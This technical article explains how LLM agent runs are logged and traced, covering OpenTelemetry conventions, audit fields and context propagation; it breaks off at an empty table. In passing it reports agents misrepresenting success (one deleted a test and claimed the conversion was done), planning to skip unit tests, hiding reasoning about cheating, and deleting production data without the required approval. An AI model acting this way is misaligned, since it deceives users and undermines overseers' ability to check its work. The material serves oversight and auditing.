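# Observability for LLM agents: event logs, user interaction traces and escalation tracking

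## Agent runs, logs and traces: the background

Observability for LLM agents is the practice of recording what an AI agent does in enough detail for people to reconstruct its behaviour. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, running in a loop that lets it call tools and act on their results. The tools may read files, run programs, search the web, send email or change entries in a database. An agent can work for hours with nobody watching, so supervising it depends on a log of its actions, a record of what its users saw and approved, and a history of what happened to each warning.

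Most of the vocabulary and much of the software for observing LLM agents come from web service monitoring. Those methods work well for measuring speed and catching outright errors, but poorly for judging whether an agent did what its user wanted.

### How a run proceeds

A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from the first instruction until it stops. Researchers also call a run a trajectory or session, and they call its readable record a transcript.

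When a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a calendar program, the request goes first to the harness, the software that runs the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime environment around the model: it hosts the agent's memory, reusable instructions and tool connections, sequences the steps and handles failures. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools into one long text and sends it to the model, a step known as a model call.

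The model can only return text. If the next step needs a tool, the text contains a structured request, such as a command to run. In a tool call, the harness checks this request against the agent's permissions, sometimes asks the user to approve it, and then runs the command. The harness adds the result, here the error message from the failing test, to the earlier text and calls the model again. The next output may be a request to open a source file, and the one after that a request to edit it. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool request, when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or when the user interrupts.

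The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness must resend the relevant history each time. In a long run, that history can exceed the amount of text the model accepts. Many frameworks then drop the oldest part, and Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that this may remove important early instructions. At step 200, the model may therefore no longer receive everything the user typed at the start.

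Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents. The harness gives each sub-agent its own instruction and series of model and tool calls, then returns its final answer to the parent agent much as it would return a tool's output. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents. One sentence from a user can start a tree of model and tool calls, and the user may see very little of it.

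### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

In software engineering, observability means being able to work out what is happening inside a system from the data it emits. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source toolkit for collecting such data. According to its *Observability primer*, engineers have instrumented a program properly when they can investigate a new problem without adding more recording code.

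A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last five minutes. A log is a series of timestamped messages from a program. An agent's event log is a time-ordered list of records, each describing one event in a run. Metrics can show that something is wrong, and log messages give details. But an ordinary log message often lacks context, such as which request it belonged to or which part of the system made the call.

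*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google dealt with this problem. A single search query might go to hundreds of query servers and to separate systems for advertisements, spelling, images and news. In all, thousands of machines could help produce one page of results. An engineer who saw that the page was slow often could not guess which service was at fault, because different teams maintained the services and the set of services changed from week to week.

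Google's Dapper attached a trace identifier to each request and passed it along with every call between machines. Each operation along the way produced a span, which is a record with a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. A span without a parent is the root. Software could follow the parent identifiers to join the scattered records into a tree, called a trace. Earlier research systems such as Magpie and X-Trace had used similar tags. Other researchers had tried to infer the connections statistically, which requires no change to the programs but takes more data. Google could add tags with little work because nearly all its programs shared a few communication libraries, where it could put the recording code. An agent's harness is a similarly convenient place for recording code because the model calls and tool calls pass through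 it.

In the calendar example, a trace might hold these spans, all with the same trace identifier:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Whole run: fix the failing test | Final answer to the user |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | Request to run the test |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call: run the test | Error message |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | Request to start a sub-agent |
| 5 | 1 | Sub-agent: find the leap-year code | File name and line number |
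| 6 | 5 | Model call | Request to search the files |
| 7 | 5 | Tool call: search | Matching lines |
| 8 | 5 | Model call | Answer to the parent agent |
| 9 | 1 | Model call | Request to edit the file |
| 10 | 1 | Tool call: edit | Success |
| 11 | 1 | Model call | Final answer |

The table shows that the agent edited the file and finished without rerunning the test, which an error rate would not reveal.

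Two of Dapper's design choices work poorly for agents. Dapper kept only a sample of traces, because recording slowed down fast services and one request in thousands proved enough for many purposes. It also stored the names of operations but, for privacy, left out the contents of messages unless a programmer chose to add some. These choices are reasonable for finding slow servers, where the same fault recurs in many similar requests. But an agent's mistake may happen only once, and the only sign of it may be in the wording of a message.

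Other companies needed tracing too, and two open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, each tried to provide a common standard. The projects merged to form OpenTelemetry, which specifies how programs generate, name and transmit traces, metrics and logs, and leaves storage and display to other products. Its conventions now extend to agents. Wang, Pei and colleagues compare 17 products for observing LLM systems, including Langfuse and LangSmith, and find that most keep the older scheme of metrics, logs and traces and add functions such as evaluating outputs. Research on the records themselves is very recent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey on 90 core studies, all from 2024 or later.

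### Why ordinary monitoring is not enough

Web services can also fail while every machine is running. OpenTelemetry's primer gives the example of a shop that is always online but does not always put the right shoes in the basket. The shop's engineers can test for this because the button the customer pressed determines the right result. An agent's instructions come in ordinary language and change from run to run, so a fixed test covers much less.

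Wang, Pei and colleagues construct two cases to show the gap. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, and the order of the calls is wrong only because of what the patient asked. In the other case, an agent handling an expense claim reads the receipt, wrongly classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, checks the policy and submits the payment. Every span in the trace completes normally.

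Failures of this kind occur in real sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding agent sessions from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation behind the work. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then told the user that the tests were converted. The code compiled and passed its automatic style check. The deletion did appear in the agent's reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts, so a reader could catch it in the full record but not in the summary. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of the sessions. This rate can't be generalised to all coding agents because the sessions came from only two sources, but the findings show that finishing without errors is weak evidence of a good result.

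A language model usually picks each piece of its output at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same request can lead to different tool calls from one run to the next. In a conventional service, programmers have largely fixed which component calls which, and with what parameters. The web pages and files an agent reads can also change between runs. Engineers therefore have no single normal path to compare a run against. They often cannot reproduce a failure by starting the agent again, so the record of the original run has to contain enough detail to explain it.

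Most of the meaning in that record is in long passages of free text. Wang, Sun and colleagues call agent logs semi-structured, because the span tree, operation types and model names are in regular fields, while user questions, retrieved documents and model messages are not. A database query can count the tool calls in a million runs in seconds, but a person or a program that can interpret language has to read the text to learn whether an agent respected the condition about the old appointment. Some of that text is the model's own account of its work, so a mistake by the model can make the record wrong.

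### Four uses of the records

Developers need records of agent runs for debugging. Wang, Pei and colleagues give the example of a refund system in which one agent checks the policy and another calls the payment service. The payment service rejects the request because a required field, the refund reason code, is missing. The error appears at the payment step, but the fault arose one step earlier, when the policy agent returned a field named "reason" instead of "refund reason code". To find this, a developer needs the exact output of every step and the link from each step to the next. The complete trace of one bad run may be enough, even if it arrives an hour late.

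Live supervision, by contrast, depends on speed. Wang, Pei and colleagues ran 32 tasks three times each and planted an error in 72 of the 96 runs, such as choosing the wrong order or skipping a policy check. Without any intervention, half the runs avoided unsafe operations. When repair began only after the final result had failed a check, 99% of the runs ended in the correct state, but the safety figure stayed at 50% because a repair could not undo a change to the wrong customer's order. When a detector read the steps during the run and interrupted it, the safety figure rose to 87.5%. The detector caught all 72 planted errors with no false alarms, though it would probably do worse on errors that nobody had planted. In the remaining failures, the agent had done something irreversible before the next check. Dapper's records usually reached the central store in under 15 seconds, though some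 took hours. Even a 15-second delay is too long for supervising an agent that issues its next command within a second or two.

People who review old runs start from questions that nobody had thought of when the runs took place. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. Such a search can take weeks without harm, but it requires that the company kept the transcripts, that they cover nearly all runs, and that one search can work across them. A system that saved one run in a thousand would have had a 99.9% chance of losing any particular run.

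People outside the company have a different problem, because they cannot open the database. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in two reviews of Anthropic. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review and did neither, but the reviewers could still judge only the company's description of the evidence. The assessors had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in outline, but readers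 have to take the rest on trust. Unlike the records a developer uses to debug a refund, records meant to convince outsiders need a way to show that they are genuine and complete, and a form that the company can release without revealing its secrets.

### The scale of agent activity

In August 2026, approximately 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to a figure from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 of the company's transcripts a week as suspicious, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts.

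It is already impractical for individual users to read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read all the output of their own agents. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing.

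## What an agent's event log should record

An event log can range from a list of tool names to the full text of the model's inputs and outputs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies the word "log" to any record that comes from using an AI system. It lists four kinds of content: model inputs, model outputs, exchanges with the environment such as tool outputs and terminal commands, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

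Which items on that list a developer should keep depends on what people will ask later: what the agent did, what information it had, who gave it permission and why it took one action and not another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper calls such an action covered but not recoverable, because an auditor can tell that the agent used the database but little else.

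### The fields and the questions they answer

Each run needs an entry that identifies the agent and the user it acted for. The entry should also give the exact versions of the model, the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions and the policy that applied, so that an investigator can check whether a recent change to any of them caused a problem across many runs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites two such changes from spring 2025. In April OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. In May a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to raise a claim about South African politics in unrelated conversations. The conversations alone would not show whether the model or the instructions were at fault. Tool definitions are included because the model reads them and an attacker can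 hide instructions in them. To rerun the agent under the same conditions, investigators also need settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

The log should record the full input to each model call, the model's full output and whatever each tool returned, so that a reader can see what information the agent had when it acted. The tool's output can differ from the text that reached the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness did not pass on all the error messages. If the log holds only the tool's output, the model will appear to have ignored an error it never received. For test runs, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends also keeping the grader's input, scoring rules and decision so that readers can check the score.

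Tool arguments are the values an agent sends with a call, such as a file path, a payment amount or an email address. They need their own fields in the log because they usually determine what the call does. The same email tool can send a lunch menu to a colleague or a contract to a journalist, and only the arguments distinguish the two calls. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call these values effect-setting arguments. In their sample records, an email entry contains the recipient's address and a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so the log can identify the document without storing a copy. Recording exact arguments need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report that their tool, which checked each call and recorded its name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds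 per call over 1,000 calls. A model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

The arguments show what the agent did, but not whether it had permission. To show that, the log has to record the credential the agent used, what the credential permits, who granted it and the result of any permission check. Ezell and colleagues would also have developers record whether the agent got access from the user, from the developer or by creating its own account. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind et al., 2026) argues that existing audit systems often capture isolated events, whereas auditors need links between the user's intent, the delegation of authority, the authorisation and the action. Each action's record therefore needs a pointer to the permission that covered it.

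Reasoning text is the most direct evidence of why an agent chose an action. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, intent often appears there before it shows in any external action. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which an agent wrote a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. Reasoning text can also help to classify ordinary mistakes, which need different fixes even when they lead to the same wrong edit. An agent may overlook a file, misunderstand it, read it correctly but choose a bad plan, or carry out a good plan badly.

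An agent can also act on something left by an earlier run. If it keeps notes between runs, the log should record each note it reads or writes, any change to the contents, and which run wrote it. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of a tool before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent added an item or found it there. Even then, the log may miss relevant state. For example, screenshots from a browser agent may not show whether the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

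Timestamps put events in order and let investigators match them with the logs of other systems. Duration, cost and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) can reveal that an agent was stuck in a loop or stopped early because it ran out of budget.

Many logs record successful actions but omit the failed attempts that led to them. Nian and colleagues imagine a company agent that tries to send an email, hits a policy block, rewrites the message and sends the second version with a person's approval. If the log holds only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the message was ordinary or was rewritten to get around the policy. Errors can also explain poor work, as in an example from Ezell and colleagues where a customer support agent gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from looking up the customer's orders.

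A missing entry is harder to interpret. A log may contain no refusals because the agent met none, or because the harness does not record them. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but they consider the problem unsolved.

### What current logging designs keep

In their November 2026 survey of 90 studies, Wang and colleagues compare 16 studies of logging on five kinds of content:

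- Execution context: the identities and changing states of the agents, linked to events.
- Inputs and results: the actual contents of prompts, responses, tool arguments and outputs. An operation's name and success code do not count.
- Runtime metadata: time, token use and cost.
- Reasoning: plans or explanations that the agent explicitly produced.
- Permission information: the access rights or limits that governed an action.

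The surveyed designs commonly record inputs, results, context and runtime metadata, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to how easily software can obtain each kind of data. Software can observe inputs and outputs directly while the agent runs, but a developer has to make the reasoning available and attach the relevant permission to each action. The survey excluded industrial documentation, so this pattern may not hold for commercial products.

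*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), an open framework for logging agents written in Python, divides its log into three "surfaces". The operational surface records calls to the agent's own functions, with their status and duration. The cognitive surface records prompts, responses and any reasoning, plan or reflection that software can pick out of the model's output. The contextual surface records exchanges with outside systems such as databases, web services and files. All records share a set of fields, including an event identifier, the time, the name of the surface and the trace and span identifiers, so a reader can follow a plan in the model's output to the function call and database query that came after it.

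AgentTrace's published algorithm stores only summaries of arguments and return values, which is less detail than the survey by Wang and colleagues implies. Its contextual surface also keeps summaries of queries and responses. In describing AgentTrace, AlSayyad and colleagues list no field for permissions and report no test of the design.

Guidance that grew out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 calls for more content, including inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Reasoning here includes how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That influence is difficult to record, because a log can show that a document reached the model but not how much the document affected the output. The guidance covers identity and permissions under separate principles, so a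 developer who follows only the passage on logs could leave them out.

A draft internet standard has the opposite emphasis. The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF (2026), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), a framework for authenticating agents and authorising their actions. It began as a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which one of the task force's working groups has since adopted. The draft creates no legal duty. It sets seven minimum items for an audit log:

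1. The agent's authenticated identifier.
2. The user or system the agent acts for, if there is one.
3. The resource or tool.
4. The action requested and the authorisation decision.
5. The time and an identifier that links related requests.
6. Any risk assessment that influenced the decision.
7. Any later remedy or withdrawal of access, with its cause.

Operators can use these items to answer most questions about who had permission. But Zhao and colleagues point out that "action requested" does not include the arguments that determine what the action does. A log could meet the minimum by recording that an authorised agent asked to send an email, without recording the recipient. The IETF draft also requires operators to keep enough information to reconstruct the agent's behaviour afterwards, which seems hard to do without the arguments. An operator who treats the seven items as a complete specification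 will therefore fall short of the draft's aim.

| Content | AgentTrace | Singapore guidance on logs | AIMS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Name | Not listed | Authenticated identifier |
| User the agent acts for | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Tool arguments | Summary | Yes | Not listed |
| Results | Summary | Yes | Not listed |
| Reasoning text | Excerpts | Yes | Not listed |
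| Permission decision | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

### A worked example: deleting expired test accounts

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete the test accounts that expired before 1 November. The company has a test database and a production database, which holds its real customers. The agent's credential, meant for maintenance work, can read and delete accounts in both. Company policy forbids agents to delete anything in production without a person's approval. A full log of the run might contain these eight events:

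| Event | Time | Type | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Run starts | User: n.silva; agent: cleanup-2; model: version 4.1; instructions: version 17; tools: version 9; policy: version 3; request: delete test accounts that expired before 1 November |
| 2 | 09:00:03 | Credential issued | Credential: db-maintenance; rights: read, delete; databases: test, production; granted by: platform team |
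| 3 | 09:00:15 | Tool call | Action: find accounts; database: test; attempts: 3; result: error, connection timed out |
| 4 | 09:01:20 | Memory read | Note: "Test accounts are now in db-2"; written by: run 412, 3 October |
| 5 | 09:01:31 | Model call | Reasoning: "The test database is not responding. The note gives db-2, so I will look there."; output: request to find accounts |
| 6 | 09:01:33 | Tool call | Action: find accounts; database: db-2 (production); filter: email contains "test", expired before 1 November; result: 214 accounts |
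| 7 | 09:01:52 | Tool call | Action: delete accounts; database: db-2 (production); filter: same as event 6; permission check: allowed under db-maintenance; approval: none; result: 214 accounts deleted |
| 8 | 09:02:05 | Run ends | Answer: "I deleted 214 expired test accounts."; cost: $0.40 |

With all eight events, an investigator can explain what went wrong. The test database was down, an old note directed the agent to the production database, and the filter matched any expired account whose email address contained "test". That would include a customer at contest@example.com. The credential permitted the deletion, although company policy did not.

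If event 1 did not record the policy version, the investigator could not tell whether the rule about production already applied that morning or was added later. Without the model and instruction versions, engineers cannot rerun the agent as it was.

If the database field is missing from events 6 and 7, nobody can determine whether the agent broke the policy. The reasoning text still mentions db-2, but only as part of a plan to look there, which does not establish where the deletion took place. Nian and colleagues prove this in general for rules that software can check. They allow three verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide, written ⊥. If a rule requires a field that is missing from every event that could help to decide whether the agent complied, the verdict is ⊥. In the example, a deletion from the test database and a deletion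 from production would leave identical records, so no method could use those records to tell the two apart, however many deletions were logged in the same format.

Without the filter, the log would show that the agent deleted 214 accounts from production but not how it selected them. Engineers would have to compare the database with a backup to learn which customers had lost their accounts. An entry for event 7 could meet the AIMS minimum by recording the agent, the user, the resource, the delete action and the decision to allow it, and still omit the filter.

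Event 7 should include its result, even though event 6 had already found 214 accounts, because the database can change between the two calls and a deletion can fail halfway. Without the result, an investigator would know only what the agent asked for.

Without event 2 and the permission check, a reader of the log can't tell whether the agent used access that someone had given it or got access some other way. The company should narrow the credential in the first case and trace a security breach in the second. AgentTrace has no field for this information.

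Without the memory record, an investigator couldn't trace the origin of the mistake, because the reasoning text mentions a note but not who wrote it or when. The same note could then mislead the next run. If the log lacked the reasoning text instead, the order of events would still suggest that the note led the agent to db-2, but the investigator would lose the only evidence about whether the agent had identified db-2 as the production database before it deleted anything.

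Without the error in event 3, the agent would appear to have gone straight to production, and engineers might overlook the failing test database. The timestamps matter for repair. If the last production backup finished at 09:01:40, engineers need the timestamps to know that it contains the lost accounts, which the agent deleted 12 seconds later. The cost in event 8 doesn't help with this investigation, but it could be the first sign of trouble in a run that looped for hours.

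### Limits of reasoning text and longer logs

Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's reasoning text, though it reads like an explanation, does not always match the process that produced the model's actions. In the example, event 5 gives the note as the reason for searching db-2. But the model might have made the same request without the note, perhaps because db-2 also appeared in a tool definition, and the log would not show this. An engineer could get better evidence by removing the note and rerunning the agent several times.

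Training can make a model's reasoning text even less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore treat reasoning text as another model output and compare it with the inputs and actions around it. A written plan that matches the later tool calls deserves more weight than an explanation that nothing else in the log supports.

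Some tools try to reconstruct an agent's reasoning when the log contains no reasoning text. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, which infers candidate reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. This inferred reasoning may suggest useful explanations, but the agent did not write it, so a log should label it as an inference and keep it separate from the original entries.

Adding more records does not necessarily solve these problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the question, not on the size of the log or the number of fields. A reviewer with complete records of ten thousand tool calls still cannot settle a dispute about permission if none of them includes the credential's scope. Some rules are also hard to check mechanically, however many fields the log has. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information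 that could identify a customer, where someone has to interpret what the agent disclosed.

Long logs can also make analysis harder. Wang and colleagues find that methods for analysing long runs increasingly filter the record before judging it. If the filter drops the decisive passage, later steps cannot recover it. Full prompts and results may also contain personal data, which is a reason not to keep them by default.

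Wang and colleagues propose an experiment to test which records matter. Researchers would withhold one type of record at a time, repeat the analysis and classify each type as essential, useful under some conditions or redundant. This is the same exercise as with the test accounts, but on many real tasks. They leave the experiment to future research, so for now developers have to guess which questions will come up. It makes sense to keep the fullest records of actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments.

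## How events are captured and joined into one trace

The log of the deleted accounts drew on several programs. The harness held the user's request and the model's reasoning, another system issued the credential, and the database counted the accounts it removed. Developers have to make each program record its part and then link the parts into one trace. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways to capture events. In integrated instrumentation, recording code runs inside the agent's own software. In boundary interception, separate software records what passes between the agent and its surroundings.

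### Recording inside the harness

A common form of instrumentation is the wrapper, a function that runs in place of another. When the harness calls a tool, the wrapper records the arguments, calls the real tool, then records and returns the result. AgentTrace, for example, finds the methods of a Python agent and wraps them. Some developers instead use callbacks or hooks, which run their code when an event occurs in an agent framework, such as the start of a model call.

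At these points the program already holds the agent's identity, the full input to the model and any reasoning the model returned, so it can store a tool call with its run and the plan that led to it. Most of the logging designs Wang and colleagues compare use instrumentation.

Logging in the harness captures only what the harness's own code handles. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's test script, and the script also deletes a folder and uploads a file to an outside server. The harness records the command and whatever the script prints. If the script prints only "all tests passed", the log has no record of the deletion or the upload.

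To instrument each framework, developers have to find suitable places to attach the code, match the framework's operations to standard names, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

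Some records are lost after the harness creates them. The Claude Agent SDK is a toolkit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's guide, the toolkit doesn't export records until a developer turns export on. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the software drops the records without an error message, unless the developer has asked for one. By default, the agent's machine sends traces and logs every five seconds, and any still waiting are lost if the process is killed. An agent that issues a command every second or two could lose its last few tool calls, which are often the ones an investigator needs after a crash. Anthropic also notes that a developer's own settings can turn off part of Claude Code's export unless an administrator locks those settings.

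### Recording at a boundary

A gateway is a server that relays agents' calls to their tools. It can record calls from agents built on any framework, without changes to their code. In a design by Mishra and colleagues, described by Wang and colleagues, a shared gateway links the actions of different agents to the permissions behind them. Another design, Agent-Sentry, intercepts security-relevant tool calls before they run. But a gateway records only what passes through it, so it would miss the test script, which runs on the agent's own machine.

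The script can't avoid going through the operating system. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small recording programs, or probes, to the system's core (the kernel) and to functions in other programs while they run. AgentSight places some probes at the interface of the software that encrypts web traffic, where the text is still readable, to capture the agent's exchanges with the model. Its kernel probes can record which programs start, which files they open or delete and which servers they connect to, including the test script's deletion and upload.

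Similar tools exist for ordinary software. OpenTelemetry's eBPF instrumentation, which reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026, captures metrics and traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

These records lack context. A kernel probe may show that process 4121 deleted a folder at 10:14:07, but not which user's request led to the deletion or which of several sub-agents ran the command. Analysts can often infer the connection from which process started which, from close timing, or from a folder name that also appears in the model's output. This inference becomes unreliable when many agents do similar work on one machine. Probes also require control of the machine, so a customer whose agent runs on a provider's servers can't use them. Nor can they record what a remote service did after receiving a request.

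Wang and colleagues find that only a few designs combine recording at a boundary with instrumentation, and they name Agent-Sentry and a format for execution records by Vispute and colleagues. Attributing boundary records to an agent takes extra work, while instrumentation depends on the particular framework that exposes the context. A developer who uses both methods faces both problems and also has to match the two sets of records. The matching is much easier if the harness attaches an identifier to each outgoing call and the gateway stores it. A combined record would let an investigator check the harness's log against one that the harness did not write.

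### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Once several programs produce spans, they need common names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI (GenAI) specify how to name each kind of span and its attributes, which are labelled values such as a model name or a token count. Three kinds of span cover most of a typical run:

| Operation | Span name | Main attributes | Content, off by default |
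|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke an agent | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model | Instructions and messages |
| Call a model | The operation and the model, such as `chat gpt-4` | Model requested and model that responded; temperature; reason for stopping; token counts | Instructions, messages and tool definitions |
| Execute a tool | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | Tool's name; identifier of the call | Arguments and result |

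OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two of these attributes, the operation name and the provider name, for every agent invocation. It requires others, such as the agent's name and the conversation identifier, when they are available. It recommends token counts and the temperature setting but does not require them.

The recorded provider name may not identify the actual provider, because several companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and recording code may label all of them "openai". The conventions allow this and suggest checking the model names and server address to identify the actual system.

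The span for invoking an agent is normally the parent of the run's model calls and tool executions. A tool execution and the model call that requested it are siblings rather than parent and child, as in the calendar example, because the model call has already finished when the tool starts. The tool call's identifier connects them, since it appears in both the model's output and the tool's span. If the log omits the model's output, a reader can match them only by the order of events, which is ambiguous when a model requests several tools at once.

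An agent span also has a kind, which is `CLIENT` if the agent usually runs in a different process from its caller, such as a remote service, and `INTERNAL` if it runs in the same process. The kind can help a reviewer find gaps in a trace, since a `CLIENT` span implies that another program did the work and may have its own records.

Software should record content only if someone has configured it to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Anthropic's Agent SDK similarly records tool names and durations by default, but not the text that the agent reads and writes. Microsoft's documentation for its agent framework goes further and recommends capturing sensitive data only in development or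 testing.

These defaults protect users, but they remove most of the evidence that a safety reviewer needs. In the test accounts example, a default trace would show that an agent named cleanup-2 ran an account-deletion tool and that the call succeeded. It would omit the database, the filter and the agent's reasoning.

Operators have options between recording everything and recording nothing. According to Honeycomb, which sells observability software, they can store large inputs and outputs elsewhere and put a reference in the span. They can also filter sensitive text in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives records and forwards them to a store. Separate storage could let many engineers see the structure of a run while only a few reviewers can read its text. Microsoft warns that recording content in both the agent and its model client stores the same prompts and responses twice,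 so operators who record content should choose one of the two.

### The present status of the conventions

Sources from mid-2026 disagree about whether the OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions are stable. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found them still in "Development", a label for conventions that may change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) reported on 22 June that the responsible group had stabilised them that month. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an August article for the software company TrueFoundry, explains that the project moved them to their own repository in June. That repository still marked them as Development and had no official release as of 21 August.

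The evidence is against Shah's claim of a stable release. OpenTelemetry's own pages on agent spans and model spans are labelled Development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the conventions' old page, mentions the new repository but no stable release. Shah's summary also lists the attribute `gen_ai.system`, which version 1.37 had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The conventions were therefore still in development in late August 2026, although many products had adopted them. Shah may have mistaken the move to a new repository for a stable release.

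Greptime lists changes to the GenAI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 reorganised how programs record chat history, because recording each message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Version 1.41 required the name of a tool span to include the tool's name, and added a span for invoking a whole workflow.

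Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, recording code that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep using its old names unless someone switches it to the new names. Two programs in one company can therefore label the same fact differently, and a search for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss every run that has only `gen_ai.system`. Some products also use their own names. The Agent SDK calls its tool span `claude_code.tool`, and Anthropic warns that this name may change between releases.

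A company that keeps traces for years should store the version of the conventions with each trace and maintain a table that matches old names to new ones. Wang and colleagues caution that even then, records with the same structure may not mean the same thing.

### How the trace identifier passes from one program to the next

Each program has to pass the trace's identifier to the next, as in Google's Dapper. Engineers call this context propagation. Programs usually send the identifier in a short string called `traceparent`, defined by the World Wide Web Consortium. The string contains the identifiers of the trace and the current span, and a flag that shows whether the sender is keeping the trace.

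Suppose the agent cleanup-2 now starts from an internal website and deletes accounts through a separate tool server. It then asks a sub-agent on another machine to check the result. The identifier would travel as follows:

1. The website receives the engineer's request, creates a trace identifier and records span A. It starts the agent and passes `traceparent` in an environment variable, a named value that a program can read when it starts.
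2. The harness reads the variable and records span B, the invocation of the agent, with A as its parent.
3. The harness calls the model and records span C under B. Both spans come from the same process, so nothing has to travel.
4. The model requests a deletion. The harness records span D for the tool call and sends the request to the tool server over MCP. MCP messages sometimes travel through a local connection that has no headers, so the harness puts `traceparent`, now with D's identifier, in a metadata field inside the message called `_meta`.
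5. The tool server reads this field and records span E with D as its parent. It then calls the accounts service over the web with E's identifier in a request header, and the service records span F.
6. The harness records span G for the request to start the sub-agent and puts G's identifier in the header. The sub-agent's harness records span H under G.
7. Each program sends its own spans to the store, which joins them into one tree.

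The Agent SDK starts with the same pattern. Anthropic explains that the SDK passes the application's `traceparent` to the agent process, which can forward it to every shell command it runs. If a command produces its own spans, they appear under the tool call that started it. A test script with its own instrumentation could therefore fill part of the gap described earlier, although a script the agent wrote would not be an independent source. When an agent starts sub-agents, their spans appear under the parent agent's tool span.

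If the tool server ignores the `_meta` field, it has no parent to point to and starts a new trace:

| Span | Recorded by | Operation | Parent if every hop works | Parent if the tool server drops the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
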